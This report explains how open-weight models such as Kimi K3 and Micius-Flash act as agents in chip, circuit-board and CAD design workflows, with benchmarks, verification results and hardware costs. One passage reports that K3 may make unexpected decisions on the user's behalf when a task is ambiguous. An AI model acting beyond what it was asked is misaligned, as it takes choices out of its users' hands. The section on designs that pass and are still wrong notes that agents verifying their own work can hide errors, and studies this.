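# Open-weight frontier models in specialised engineering: who can use them and how they can be governed

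## Open-weight models and engineering design workflows

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download the model and, with suitable computers, run a private copy. Some of these are now frontier models, with general capabilities at or near the highest available. Engineers have begun to connect them to design software. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) gave six circuit-design tasks to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model completed five of them, including the design of an amplifier from a written specification. The implications for others who download Kimi K3 depend on how companies release models and how engineers turn a specification into something a factory can make.

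### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights in many calculations, and produces new text one piece at a time. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Nobody can tell what the model has learned about circuits by reading the file. To change how the model behaves, a user trains it further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning.

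The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the release options on a scale from least to most open. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use at all. Next come models available through apps and APIs, some of which let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights, and then models with downloadable weights. At the other end are releases that also include the training data and code and put no restrictions on use.

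People can also use an open-weight model as a service, and many never handle the weights themselves. Willison noted that on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, the model marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers for the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Once the weights are published, the developer no longer decides alone who may run the model and cannot take the copies back.

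The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI that requires more than downloadable weights. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers meet these requirements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required information about the data. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

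An engineer who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot look up which circuits were in its training data, and so cannot easily tell whether a design it produces is new or reproduced from that data.

Everyday usage blurs the distinction between "open source" and "open weight". The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses "open source" throughout, while explaining that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight", and K3's licence puts conditions on some commercial uses.

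### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from China. By late November Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily describes as the largest open model by parameter count. Willison reported that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 when it was announced in October, behind only Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The other main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Tencent (Hy) and MiniMax. American developers of open-weight models include Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), NVIDIA (Nemotron), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) and IBM (Granite). RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* observes that American open-weight models are generally smaller, and OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten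 most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. The count covers only traffic through OpenRouter.

### How an agent works with tools

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software tools by an ordinary program. The program sends the model a task and a list of the commands it may use, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command, captures the tool's output, and adds it to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the time runs out.

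*PCBRouteAgent* (2026), a study of agents that route the wiring on circuit boards, points to the same pattern in electronic design systems that do different jobs. The agent proposes an action, receives evidence from an engineering tool, and uses it to choose the next action. In a detailed example, Yoshioka had agents design analogue circuits. Each agent wrote small programs to generate a circuit and its layout, then ran the simulator and the checking tools from the command line. It read short text summaries and pictures of the layout, then rewrote its programs. Each pass took from a few minutes to tens of minutes, and an agent made tens to hundreds of passes. The human set the specification but took no part in these passes.

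The model's weights do not change during such a run, and anything the agent learns is kept in its working text and files. The model can therefore be swapped for another, and Yoshioka used closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models on university servers. The design tools are separate products with their own owners. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey, reports that two of the large vendors, Cadence and Siemens, now sell agents for these tools.

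### From a specification to a layout file

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check chips. LibreLane is a free package that links open-source EDA tools into one automated run. Its *Newcomers’ Tutorial* shows the whole sequence on a very small digital chip design, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers.

The one-sentence specification calls for a circuit that multiplies two signed 32-bit numbers, outputs the 64-bit product, signals when it is ready, and works with a clock that ticks every 25 nanoseconds. A designer describes the circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. Verilog looks like programming, but it describes physical parts that all work at once. Registers hold values, and logic computes their next values at each tick. This multiplier processes one of its two numbers one bit at a time and adds up the partial results,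 much as in long multiplication on paper.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware code | Written specification | Verilog files | Verilator, which flags faulty or suspicious code |
| Simulation | Verilog files, test inputs, expected answers | The circuit's simulated outputs | A simulator running the designer's tests |
| Synthesis | Verilog files, the factory's catalogue of logic cells | Netlist: a list of cells and their connections | Yosys and follow-up checks, which look for logic that matches no available cell |
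| Placement and routing | Netlist, chip outline, clock target | A position for every cell and a path for every wire | OpenROAD, with interim timing estimates |
| Timing analysis | Routed design, wire delays, clock target | Time margin on every signal path | OpenROAD's timing analyser: no negative margins |
| Layout export | Routed design, drawings of the cells | Layout file in the GDSII format | The two checks below |
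| Design-rule check (DRC) | Layout file, the factory's rules | List of violations | Magic and KLayout: no violations |
| Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) | Layout, netlist | Comparison of the two circuits | Netgen: the circuits match |

Logic cells are small ready-made circuits, such as an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. They come with the process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes what a chip factory's process can make. The tutorial uses SKY130, a PDK that Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater have made public. Synthesis turns the multiplier into a parts list that includes 64 of one type of inverter and 31 of one type of NAND gate. Placement and routing then turn the list into a physical layout. The tools set the outline and the power lines, place the cells in rows, build a branching network that carries the clock signal to every register, and draw the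 remaining wires on layers of metal.

The final checks before a design goes to the factory are called sign-off. One of these, timing analysis, checks that each signal reaches the next register neither too early nor too late. Heat, voltage and small manufacturing variations change a circuit's speed, so the tutorial's run repeats the calculation for nine combinations of conditions, from −40 °C to 100 °C. The multiplier passes all nine, and its smallest margins are 16.2 of the 25 nanoseconds against late arrival and 0.11 nanoseconds against early arrival.

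DRC checks whether the factory can make the shapes. A typical rule sets the minimum gap between two pieces of metal. LibreLane runs two DRC programs because each catches errors that the other misses. LVS extracts the circuit from the drawing and compares it with the netlist to find wires that touch when they should not, incomplete connections and missing parts. The GDSII file that passes these checks contains the shapes for the masks, the stencils that the factory uses to print each layer of the chip.

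Real products take far longer than this example suggests. Verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, takes up to 70% of total project effort on some chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*.

### Why clear passes and failures suit agents

Chip design software can catch some of an agent's mistakes automatically, whereas a person has to read a model's essay to judge its quality. An agent that places two wires too close together, for example, can run the design-rule check to locate the error. Each mistake uses some minutes of computing time but no silicon. FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025) explains that LibreLane treats each step as a function that takes one state of the design and produces a new one. It never overwrites the old state, so an agent can return to the last version that worked.

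Yoshioka found that scripting every tool and summarising its output as text improved the agents' productivity more than any other infrastructure. The resulting advice is to write specifications as unambiguous pass-or-fail criteria with exact test conditions, because agents take them literally. One agent drew a clock-generating circuit of 1.50 square millimetres when it had no area limit, and the design shrank to 0.28 square millimetres once a limit was added.

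But a pass covers only what the check measures. Timing analysis does not check whether the circuit computes the right thing. If the designer of the multiplier had described an adder by mistake, the layout could still pass timing, DRC and LVS. Only tests that simulate the circuit and compare it with the specification would catch the error, and somebody has to write them. If the agent writes both the circuit and the tests, the same misreading of the specification can end up in both.

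Tools can also wrongly pass a design. In one of Yoshioka's runs, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a signal quality of 66.99 decibels for an analogue-to-digital converter that needed at least 60. The tool that estimates the wiring's electrical effects had mishandled coupling between neighbouring wires, and a corrected calculation gave 57.67. The agent then found the cause of the loss, rearranged the layout and met the target. Another agent, with less supervision, finished a converter layout in under half an hour that passed DRC and LVS but missed the performance target the agent had set itself. Yoshioka's remedy is to have something other than the design agent recompute the important results from raw data. That seems right, and it means that chip design suits agents best where someone has already worked out what to check.

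### Four things that are easy to confuse

Even if a downloadable model has designed a circuit, four separate achievements are still needed before anyone who downloads it can make chips.

- Having the weights means holding a copy of the file, which takes a download link, a lot of storage and, for lawful use, compliance with the licence.
- Running the model means getting answers from it at a useful speed, and for the largest models this requires substantial computing power and technical expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).
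- Finishing a design means carrying a specification through to a layout that passes sign-off, with suitable EDA software, a factory's PDK and enough knowledge to notice what the checks leave out.
- Making the product means finding a factory that will accept the layout and manufacture it, and then packaging and testing the chips that come back.

Different people can refuse a user at each of these points. Moonshot decides whether to publish the weights of its next model but has no authority over SkyWater's factory, and SkyWater can't control who downloads Kimi K3. A control point is a place where someone can refuse, check or stop a user. Publishing weights removes some control points but leaves others in place.

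Not every user passes through all four in order. A customer of a hosting company runs Kimi K3 without having the weights. For part of its work, Yoshioka's university needed weights it could run on its own servers before an agent could start on the design, because a confidentiality agreement barred the researchers from sending the commercial PDK's files to a cloud model.

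## What open-weight models have designed so far

People use the phrase "AI designed a chip" for results at three different levels. The lowest is a part, such as a block of hardware code or a small program that passes its tests. The next is a completed workflow, in which the model turns a specification into files that pass sign-off, or the equivalent checks in another field. The highest is a product that works when built, which only measurements of the built product can establish. By late 2026 open-weight models had completed workflows for small chips and simple circuit boards. Their clearest successes at the highest level are in software, which a user can build and run in seconds.

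### Kimi K3's 48-hour chip run

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post announcing the model, describes a chip that K3 designed to run a very small language model with the same architecture as K3. The company calls it an early proof of concept. K3 built, improved and verified the design in a single 48-hour run without human help, using open-source EDA software and logic cells from the free Nangate 45 nm library.

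The design fits within 4 square millimetres and contains 1.46 million cells. It has 0.277 megabytes of SRAM, a fast type of on-chip memory, and an array of circuits that multiply and add 4-bit numbers, the operations that make up most of the work of running a language model. The design passes timing analysis at 100 MHz, or 100 million clock ticks per second. Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* gives its simulated speed as 8,721 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) per second, or about 11,500 clock ticks per token.

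This machine is tiny by AI hardware standards. Its SRAM could hold at most about 550,000 4-bit weights, and K3 has roughly five million times as many.

The run is impressive mainly for its length. A designer of such a chip has to divide the work between memory and arithmetic, write the code, test it, and revise it when timing analysis finds a path that is too slow. An agent that writes good Verilog but loses track of its earlier decisions would not finish. Moonshot AI itself lists two weaknesses of K3 that matter in long runs. K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a task is ambiguous, and its output can become very unstable if the surrounding program fails to pass back all of its earlier reasoning. Neither problem ruined the chip run, but one success doesn't show how often K3 would succeed.

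On the published evidence, the chip project falls just short of a completed workflow. The post reports area, timing and simulated speed, but no results for the design-rule or layout-versus-schematic checks and no estimate of power use. K3 also verified its own work, so its tests may contain the same mistakes as the design. Outsiders can look for such errors themselves, because Moonshot has published two code repositories that K3 wrote, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's research notes on the release. One of them, nano-kpu, appears to be the chip project. Both are labelled as demonstrations, not products.

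### Why no factory can make it

The Nangate library is used with FreePDK45, a PDK that academics at North Carolina State University wrote for teaching and research. Its design rules and transistor models look realistic, but they describe a generic 45-nanometre process that no factory runs, so K3's chip cannot be manufactured from its present files.

To manufacture the design, an engineer would have to choose a real factory's PDK, replace the memory blocks with ones that suit that factory, and repeat synthesis, placement, routing and all the checks that follow. Most of the hardware code could stay the same, but a clock speed that works with Nangate cells may not work with others.

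The library is a good choice for a demonstration because it is free, requires no confidentiality agreement, and is used by so many researchers that they can compare their results. SKY130, the public kit from the multiplier example, does describe a process that a factory runs, but by simple scaling the same design would take up about eight times the area at 130 nanometres, or more than 30 square millimetres.

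Digital Citizen adds that simulation, even of a manufacturable design, leaves out factors such as variation between chips, memory behaviour, power delivery, heat and packaging.

### Programs for graphics processors

K3's second engineering test produced kernels that already work. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor that runs most AI models. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, depending on how well they move data around the processor. Moonshot AI gave several models identical isolated environments and up to 24 hours each to measure, rewrite and re-time kernels. The tests covered NVIDIA's H200 and a processor from a second vendor, which Moonshot does not name.

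*Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (Lü [吕], 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives figures from Moonshot's technical report. K3 cut the running time of one kernel from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. It cut two others by 55.1% and 73.6%, making the last of these nearly four times as fast, and brought the fourth close to the hardware's peak speed.

By Moonshot's account, K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and substantially better than Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. That ranking calls for caution because Moonshot chose the tasks, and two of the kernels implement the company's own techniques, which K3 uses and which might give it an advantage. A third party ran the Claude Fable 5 tests, and some of the answers may have come from a weaker model. In another Moonshot benchmark, requests that Fable refused under its usage policy went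 automatically to Opus 4.8. Moonshot also accepted small losses of numerical precision from most of the models.

The speed-ups are much less doubtful than the ranking, because timing a kernel on a real processor measures the finished product. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot AI team's kernel optimisation.

K3 then wrote a compiler called MiniTriton, which turns kernels written in a Python-like language into instructions for NVIDIA GPUs. On the benchmarks it supports, MiniTriton matches or beats Triton, the widely used compiler it is modelled on. MiniTriton also supported a complete training run of nanoGPT, a small language model, and the training error closely followed that of the reference version. This is a harder test than timing kernels one by one, because a training run uses many kernels together over thousands of steps.

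### Hardware code under stricter tests

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) at imec, the Belgian semiconductor research centre, measured K3's chip-design skills more carefully. In *ChipArc*, they built an agent system around the model and ran it on hundreds of hardware-code tasks. K3 proposes code and diagnoses failures, but an ordinary program decides which version to keep, based only on the benchmark's official tests. The program tests every proposal and ranks it by how far the code gets, from failing to compile to passing every test. A new version replaces the old one only if it ranks higher.

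For each task, K3 writes up to five drafts. If none passes, it repairs the best one for up to 18 rounds, and if it gets stuck, it starts again with new drafts. Agents working on different tasks share short records of the repairs they have tried, including those that failed.

Most of the tasks come from CVDP, a benchmark of engineer-written problems about creating, modifying, connecting and debugging hardware code. The rest come from ChipBench, which draws on open-source processors and competition problems. The last column shows the results after the researchers added stricter tests.

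| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed official tests | Model cost per solved task | Passed with stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, agent tasks (average of three runs) | 92 | 88.7 | $1.19 | 87.3 |
| CVDP, single-file tasks | 302 | 286 | $1.04 | 275 |
| CVDP, large code repositories | 75 | 73 | $1.74 | 64 |
| ChipBench (average of three runs) | 43 | 38.3 | $0.80 | 38.3 |

Feedback accounts for a large share of these scores. On the 302-task set, K3's first drafts passed on 182 tasks, or 60%, and further drafts and repairs raised that to 95%. The design of the agent system matters less than whether one is used. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues also ran K3 inside two earlier systems, ACE-RTL and MAGE, where it solved an average of 83.3 and 80.7 of the 92 agent tasks, respectively. They had to modify ACE-RTL because its developers have not released the specialised model it normally uses. An older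 open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, still solved 33.7 of the 43 ChipBench tasks inside ChipArc, for $0.16 each.

### Designs that pass and are still wrong

The same researchers then asked how many of the passing designs were correct. They took 448 of K3's designs that had passed CVDP's official tests, and for 216 of these they had something to compare the design with, such as the original code or a second passing solution to the same task. They compared them using bounded model checking, which searches for any permitted sequence of inputs, up to a set number of clock ticks, that makes two circuits behave differently. Whenever it found one, they reproduced the difference in simulation and read the specification to decide whether K3's design was wrong. They also reran many of the official tests with different random inputs.

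At least 31 of the 448 designs were wrong. One was a network receiver that flagged every valid packet as an error, and K3 had left in place the bug the task asked it to fix. A processor core halted normal work with an error on a large class of memory writes. A stopwatch failed on 21 of 40 sets of random inputs and had passed the official test by luck.

The overall rate is about 7%, but that average includes more than two hundred designs with nothing to compare them against. Fixing bugs in large repositories is the task that looks most like an engineer's daily work. For these fixes, the researchers could compare 46 designs with the file from before the benchmark's makers inserted the bug. Of those, 13 (28%) were wrong, although one of the errors only slowed the circuit down.

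Weak tests explain much of this. The researchers made small deliberate changes to K3's CVDP designs and to ChipBench's reference designs. Of the changes that affected the output, CVDP's tests detected 74% and ChipBench's detected 93%. Six of the CVDP tests could not fail, one of them because it compared its reference model with itself.

These are good results for a part, the lowest level on the scale, and they suggest that thorough testing is now the scarce resource. A company that used K3 for hardware code would need to check the output more strictly than the benchmarks do. The researchers turned 25 of the counterexamples into extra tests, which ChipArc can use to reject the wrong designs automatically.

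### From code to layout for $55

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues also took one design, a small accelerator for RSA encryption, through to a layout. RSA raises numbers to large powers and keeps only the remainder after a division. The benchmark supplied several building blocks, one of which had two inputs swapped. K3 had to select the right blocks, repair the faulty one and write the controller that connects them. One of its first five drafts passed every test, and this stage cost $0.43.

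The agents then tried to make the circuit smaller and faster. In each round they changed one thing, and the controlling program kept the change only if the design still passed every check and measured better. The whole campaign took 119 agent sessions and 1,492 evaluations, and using the model cost $55.

| Measure | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the logic cells | 6,867 µm² | 2,223 µm² |
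| Clock ticks per operation | 229 | 59.6 |
| Energy per operation | 0.785 nanojoules | 0.130 nanojoules |
| Shortest workable clock period | 20.35 nanoseconds | 1.47 nanoseconds |

The improvements look dramatic partly because the starting point was poor. K3's first version performed an entire division in one clock tick, which takes a large block of logic and slows the clock for the whole chip. A competent designer would normally spread the division over many ticks, and that was one of the main changes the agents made. The researchers call the first version naive and do not compare the result with an expert's design or with the commercial design flows they cite. The campaign therefore shows that K3 can find standard improvements cheaply and prove that each one helps, but not whether it could improve on a good engineer's circuit.

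The design is also very small. The benchmark tests it on 4- to 16-bit numbers, while real RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. The finished layout is 79 micrometres on each side, about the width of a human hair, and again uses the Nangate library.

A formal check in this campaign found that the circuit ignored a new start signal if it arrived just after a job had finished. Simulation had missed this error because the official tests always left a pause between jobs. The model checker produced a twelve-step example of the fault, and K3 fixed it by changing eight lines. On the scale used here, this is a completed workflow, although the physical steps would have to be redone before the design could be manufactured.

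### Micius-Flash, a small specialised model

K3 is a very large general model. By contrast, *Micius-Flash* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model trained specifically for engineering, mainly semiconductors and circuit boards. It has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of K3's size.

The team fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B into four specialists, for semiconductor knowledge, hardware code, circuit images and tool use. To merge the specialists' skills into one model, they had that model attempt tasks and trained its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. For the coding examples, they kept only code that compiled and passed simulation. This training requires the starting model's weights, so it depended on Alibaba's decision to publish them.

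The next table compares Micius-Flash with its starting model, two larger open-weight models and one closed model. All scores are percentages. The first row gives the average across the study's twelve hardware-code benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Micius-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 hardware-code tests | 49.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
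| VerilogEval-v2: code from a description | 77.8 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| RTLLM-v2: larger designs | 65.1 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| ChipBench | 39.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| Rule2DRC: writing design-rule checks | 4.9 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 75.5 | 48.3 |
| SemiBench: semiconductor knowledge | 42.5 | 45.5 | 67.7 | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| Semiconductor Agent | 45.2 | 22.7 | 57.3 | 87.3 | 62.4 |
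| PCB Agent: circuit boards | 60.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

Specialised training raised Micius-Flash's hardware-code average by 15 points, bringing the small model level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its score for semiconductor knowledge, measured by SemiBench, rose by only seven points and stayed far behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. This suggests that a small model can learn a field's procedures more easily than its facts. GPT-5.6 Sol leads or ties on most of these rows, with its largest leads in writing design-rule checks, semiconductor knowledge and multi-step semiconductor tasks.

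Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Gao and colleagues created SemiBench and both agent benchmarks, and they used evaluation results to decide what further training data to produce. The circuit-board scores are all consistent with a 30-task test, which would put Micius-Flash one task ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Gao and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 but report no results for its successor, K3.

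ChipBench scores also depend on the testing method. Every model in the table scores between 39% and 51%, while K3 inside ChipArc solved 89% of its ChipBench tasks. K3 is newer and larger, and the task sets were not identical, but ChipArc also let K3 see the official test results and try again.

### An image-filter chip and some circuit boards

Gao and colleagues connected Micius-Flash to EDA software and had it design a chip that finds edges in a greyscale image as the pixels stream in. The model wrote the hardware code and a separate reference program to check it against, then ran synthesis, placement and routing. The first layout was too slow because the signals had to pass through too much logic in one clock cycle. Micius-Flash read the timing report and split the arithmetic in the hardware code into shorter stages. It then had to delay the control signals so they would still arrive with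 the data. The final design passed at 100 MHz, and the model added a layout-versus-schematic check.

The model completed the workflow and corrected a typical kind of fault, one that appears in the layout but is caused by the code. It again used the Nangate and FreePDK45 process files. A model that can run on a well-equipped workstation therefore got through the same kind of flow as K3, but for a far simpler chip.

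The circuit boards are simpler still. In KiCad, a free program for drawing circuits and laying out boards, Micius-Flash designed a 5-volt power switch (nine components), a light that a button turns on and off (13) and a single-cell battery charger (seven). It also repaired a keyboard circuit by reconnecting one pin without disturbing the other 20 components. The model used KiCad's electrical and layout checks and delivered ordinary project files that an engineer can open and edit.

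Gao and colleagues report no measurements on built boards. This matters for a battery charger because a board can pass every connection check and still overheat. The boards use standard parts, and a hobbyist could probably build and test one within weeks, so getting from a completed workflow to a working product is much quicker than it is for a chip.

### Mechanical design and simulation

Open-weight models have also worked with computer-aided design (CAD) software, in which engineers draw parts in three dimensions. Micius-Flash wrote an extension for an open-source CAD program that places holes in circular or straight patterns and lists them in a report. The model started from a one-paragraph request and the program's official documentation. The CAD program rejected the model's first package because of a formatting error, so the model searched the installed files for the error message and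 worked out the expected format. The finished extension has 376 lines of code. The session lasted 33 minutes and took 29 calls to the model.

In a longer test, Micius-Flash had to imitate an existing 3D modelling program without seeing the source code. It operated the original like a user, opening menus and taking screenshots, and rebuilt the main functions over ten rounds. After each round, the testers' software replayed the same inputs on both programs and returned the differences. The run took 18 hours and about 1,800 model calls. The copy reproduces the original's starting scene, layout, basic shapes and materials, which is a small part of what a full modelling suite can do.

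Both results are software that runs, so they belong at the highest level, but the model built a tool for engineers rather than a mechanical part. Moonshot also names CAD among the uses of K3's ability to read screenshots, but its benchmark table contains no CAD test.

In a simulated battery test, a task closer to laboratory engineering, Micius-Flash operated a switch and a variable resistor, read voltmeter and ammeter dials from images, and took measurements at five loads. From these it estimated the battery's voltage to within 0.0032 volts. Its estimate of the internal resistance was off by 10.7%, which was within the test's limits. The experiment took 25 minutes.

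Mechanical parts would be harder for an agent to design than circuits, because the available checks are less conclusive. Software can determine whether a circuit layout breaks a factory's spacing rule. A stress simulation of a bracket calculates a result for whatever loads and supports the user enters, and if the user forgets that the bracket also vibrates, the result won't reveal the omission. Fluid simulation has the same problem and others, such as choosing a fine enough grid. An agent can run these programs from the command line as easily as it runs EDA software, but an engineer has to decide whether the simulated situation resembles the real one. The CAD extension and the battery test do not measure that judgement.

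### Comparisons with closed and mixed systems

The most complete chip workflow in this group comes from a system whose underlying model is unclear. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes four cooperating agents. One plans and carries out the work, another runs the checks, a third diagnoses failures, and the last condenses the growing record so that the model can keep reading it. The team gave the system a written specification for a RISC-V processor, which uses a free and open instruction set, in three stages of increasing difficulty, ending with a small complete system with memory, a timer and connections for other devices.

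ChipOmni needed 16 planning sessions and solved 12 recorded problems, with no human help after the start. Some were mundane, such as a tool timing out and syntax errors in the start-up code. Others kept coming back and forced changes to the processor itself. The first routing of the layout produced 82,385 design-rule violations, which seven rounds of routing reduced to zero. The final layout passed timing, design-rule, layout-versus-schematic and several other checks.

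| Chip | Model | Logic cells | Area | Clock | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model chip, Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 1.46 million | 4 mm² | 100 MHz | Simulation, timing |
| RSA accelerator, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 1,495 | 0.006 mm² | 680 MHz | Simulation, formal check, timing, routing rules |
| Image filter, Gao and colleagues | Micius-Flash | Not given | Not given | 100 MHz | Simulation, timing, LVS |
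| RISC-V system, Wang, Mao and colleagues | Not named | 224,181 | 5.42 mm² | 25 MHz | Simulation, timing, DRC, LVS, voltage drop |

K3's chip has the most cells, but ChipOmni's has the most complete set of reported checks. Its 25 MHz clock is a modest target, and timing analysis found that signals arrived almost 24 nanoseconds early in a 40-nanosecond period. Its 1.8-volt supply would fit an older process such as SKY130. Wang, Mao and colleagues note that nobody has fabricated the chip and that only silicon testing can validate its function and performance.

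They used both open-weight and closed models in their benchmarks but don't name the model behind the processor run. The run therefore can't count as an achievement of open-weight models or as evidence that closed ones are ahead.

Design Conductor, a separate agent system, also took a processor from a written specification to a layout file, according to Wang, Mao and colleagues. The title of its 2026 paper describes the processor as running at 1.5 GHz and able to run Linux, a far more ambitious target than ChipOmni's small controller. The reference list of *LATCH* (2026), a study of timing optimisation, includes a successor, Design Conductor 2.0, which took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. The accelerator is close in purpose to K3's chip but took somewhat longer. Hours and clock speeds are a poor basis for ranking the systems because they depend on the size of the design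 and on each team's process files and computers.

Comparing models within the same system is fairer. Wang, Mao and colleagues did this with 30 analogue circuit tasks. In an earlier agent system, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 81.8% of single attempts and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on 87.9%. In ChipOmni, the rates were 91.8% and 92.7%, so the closed model's lead shrank from about six percentage points to about one. Both models solved every task at least once, so the test has little room to show a difference between them.

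The gap is still wide on harder work. On Gao and colleagues' multi-step semiconductor tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% and Micius-Flash, the best open model they tested, scored 62%. K3 completed five of Yoshioka's six analogue tasks, which suggests that the gap is narrower for the newest open-weight models, but six tasks are too few to measure it.

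## Hardware, hosting and licences: who can run a large open-weight model

Anyone with an internet connection can download Kimi K3. Its files total 1.56 terabytes, which fit on a 2-terabyte drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a 1-gigabit connection. Running the model is much harder. The smallest practical set-ups rent for about $90 an hour, so most people who use K3 pay a company that already runs it.

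### How much memory the weights need

Large models run on accelerators, processors that specialise in AI calculations. NVIDIA's GPUs are the most common. An accelerator works at full speed only on weights in its own fast memory. Multiplying the number of parameters by the size of each one gives the memory the model needs. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them 4 bits long, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

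At the same precision, a 27-billion-parameter model such as Micius-Flash needs 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, points out that K3's files come to 1,561 gigabytes, about 160 more than this calculation gives. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights. The rest probably comes from layers that use more than 4 bits per weight.

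The table divides 1,561 gigabytes by the memory of each of four NVIDIA accelerators. The last column gives the smallest set-up listed for each accelerator in the K3 deployment guide for SGLang, a free program for running language models.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Needed to hold the weights | Smallest listed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (four servers) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (two servers) |
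| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (two servers) |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (one server) |

The set-ups are larger than the division suggests because these accelerators usually come eight to a server. Eight B200s have just 25 gigabytes too little memory, so the user needs a second server. The guide also has instructions for AMD's accelerators and Huawei's Ascend chips.

The server also needs spare memory to store a record of each conversation in progress, so the model doesn't have to reread all the text before each new token. Eight B300s have 743 gigabytes left after loading K3, yet *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another free program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting. In SGLang's standard test, the spare memory limits the server to 101 requests at a time.

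K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one token, or 104 billion by Moonshot AI's count. Nearly every one of its 93 layers contains 896 small networks, called experts, from which a router makes a new selection of 16 for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the selection can't be known in advance and the server has to keep all the experts in memory.

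A user could keep the experts on disk and load them when the router selects them, but this would be very slow. The active parameters take up about 52 gigabytes, so a drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds per token. K3 generates 32.9 tokens a second through an API, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so the disk user would need nearly six months to generate what the API can produce in a day.

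### What 48 hours of Kimi K3 costs

Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them. This is advice about efficiency, aimed at companies with many users, and not a minimum. It does give an upper estimate for a run as long as the chip project:

64 accelerators × 48 hours = 3,072 accelerator-hours

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November and the older H100 at $2.95. At those prices, renting 64 B300s for 48 hours would cost about $33,300, and 64 H100s about $9,100. Prices vary widely between sellers. In October, Thunder Compute listed B300s from $7.10 an hour at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon, at which the same B300 job would cost from $21,800 to $54,700.

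The smallest set-ups could be enough for a single user. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour in July. The same 32 H100s would cost $94 an hour at the late November price.

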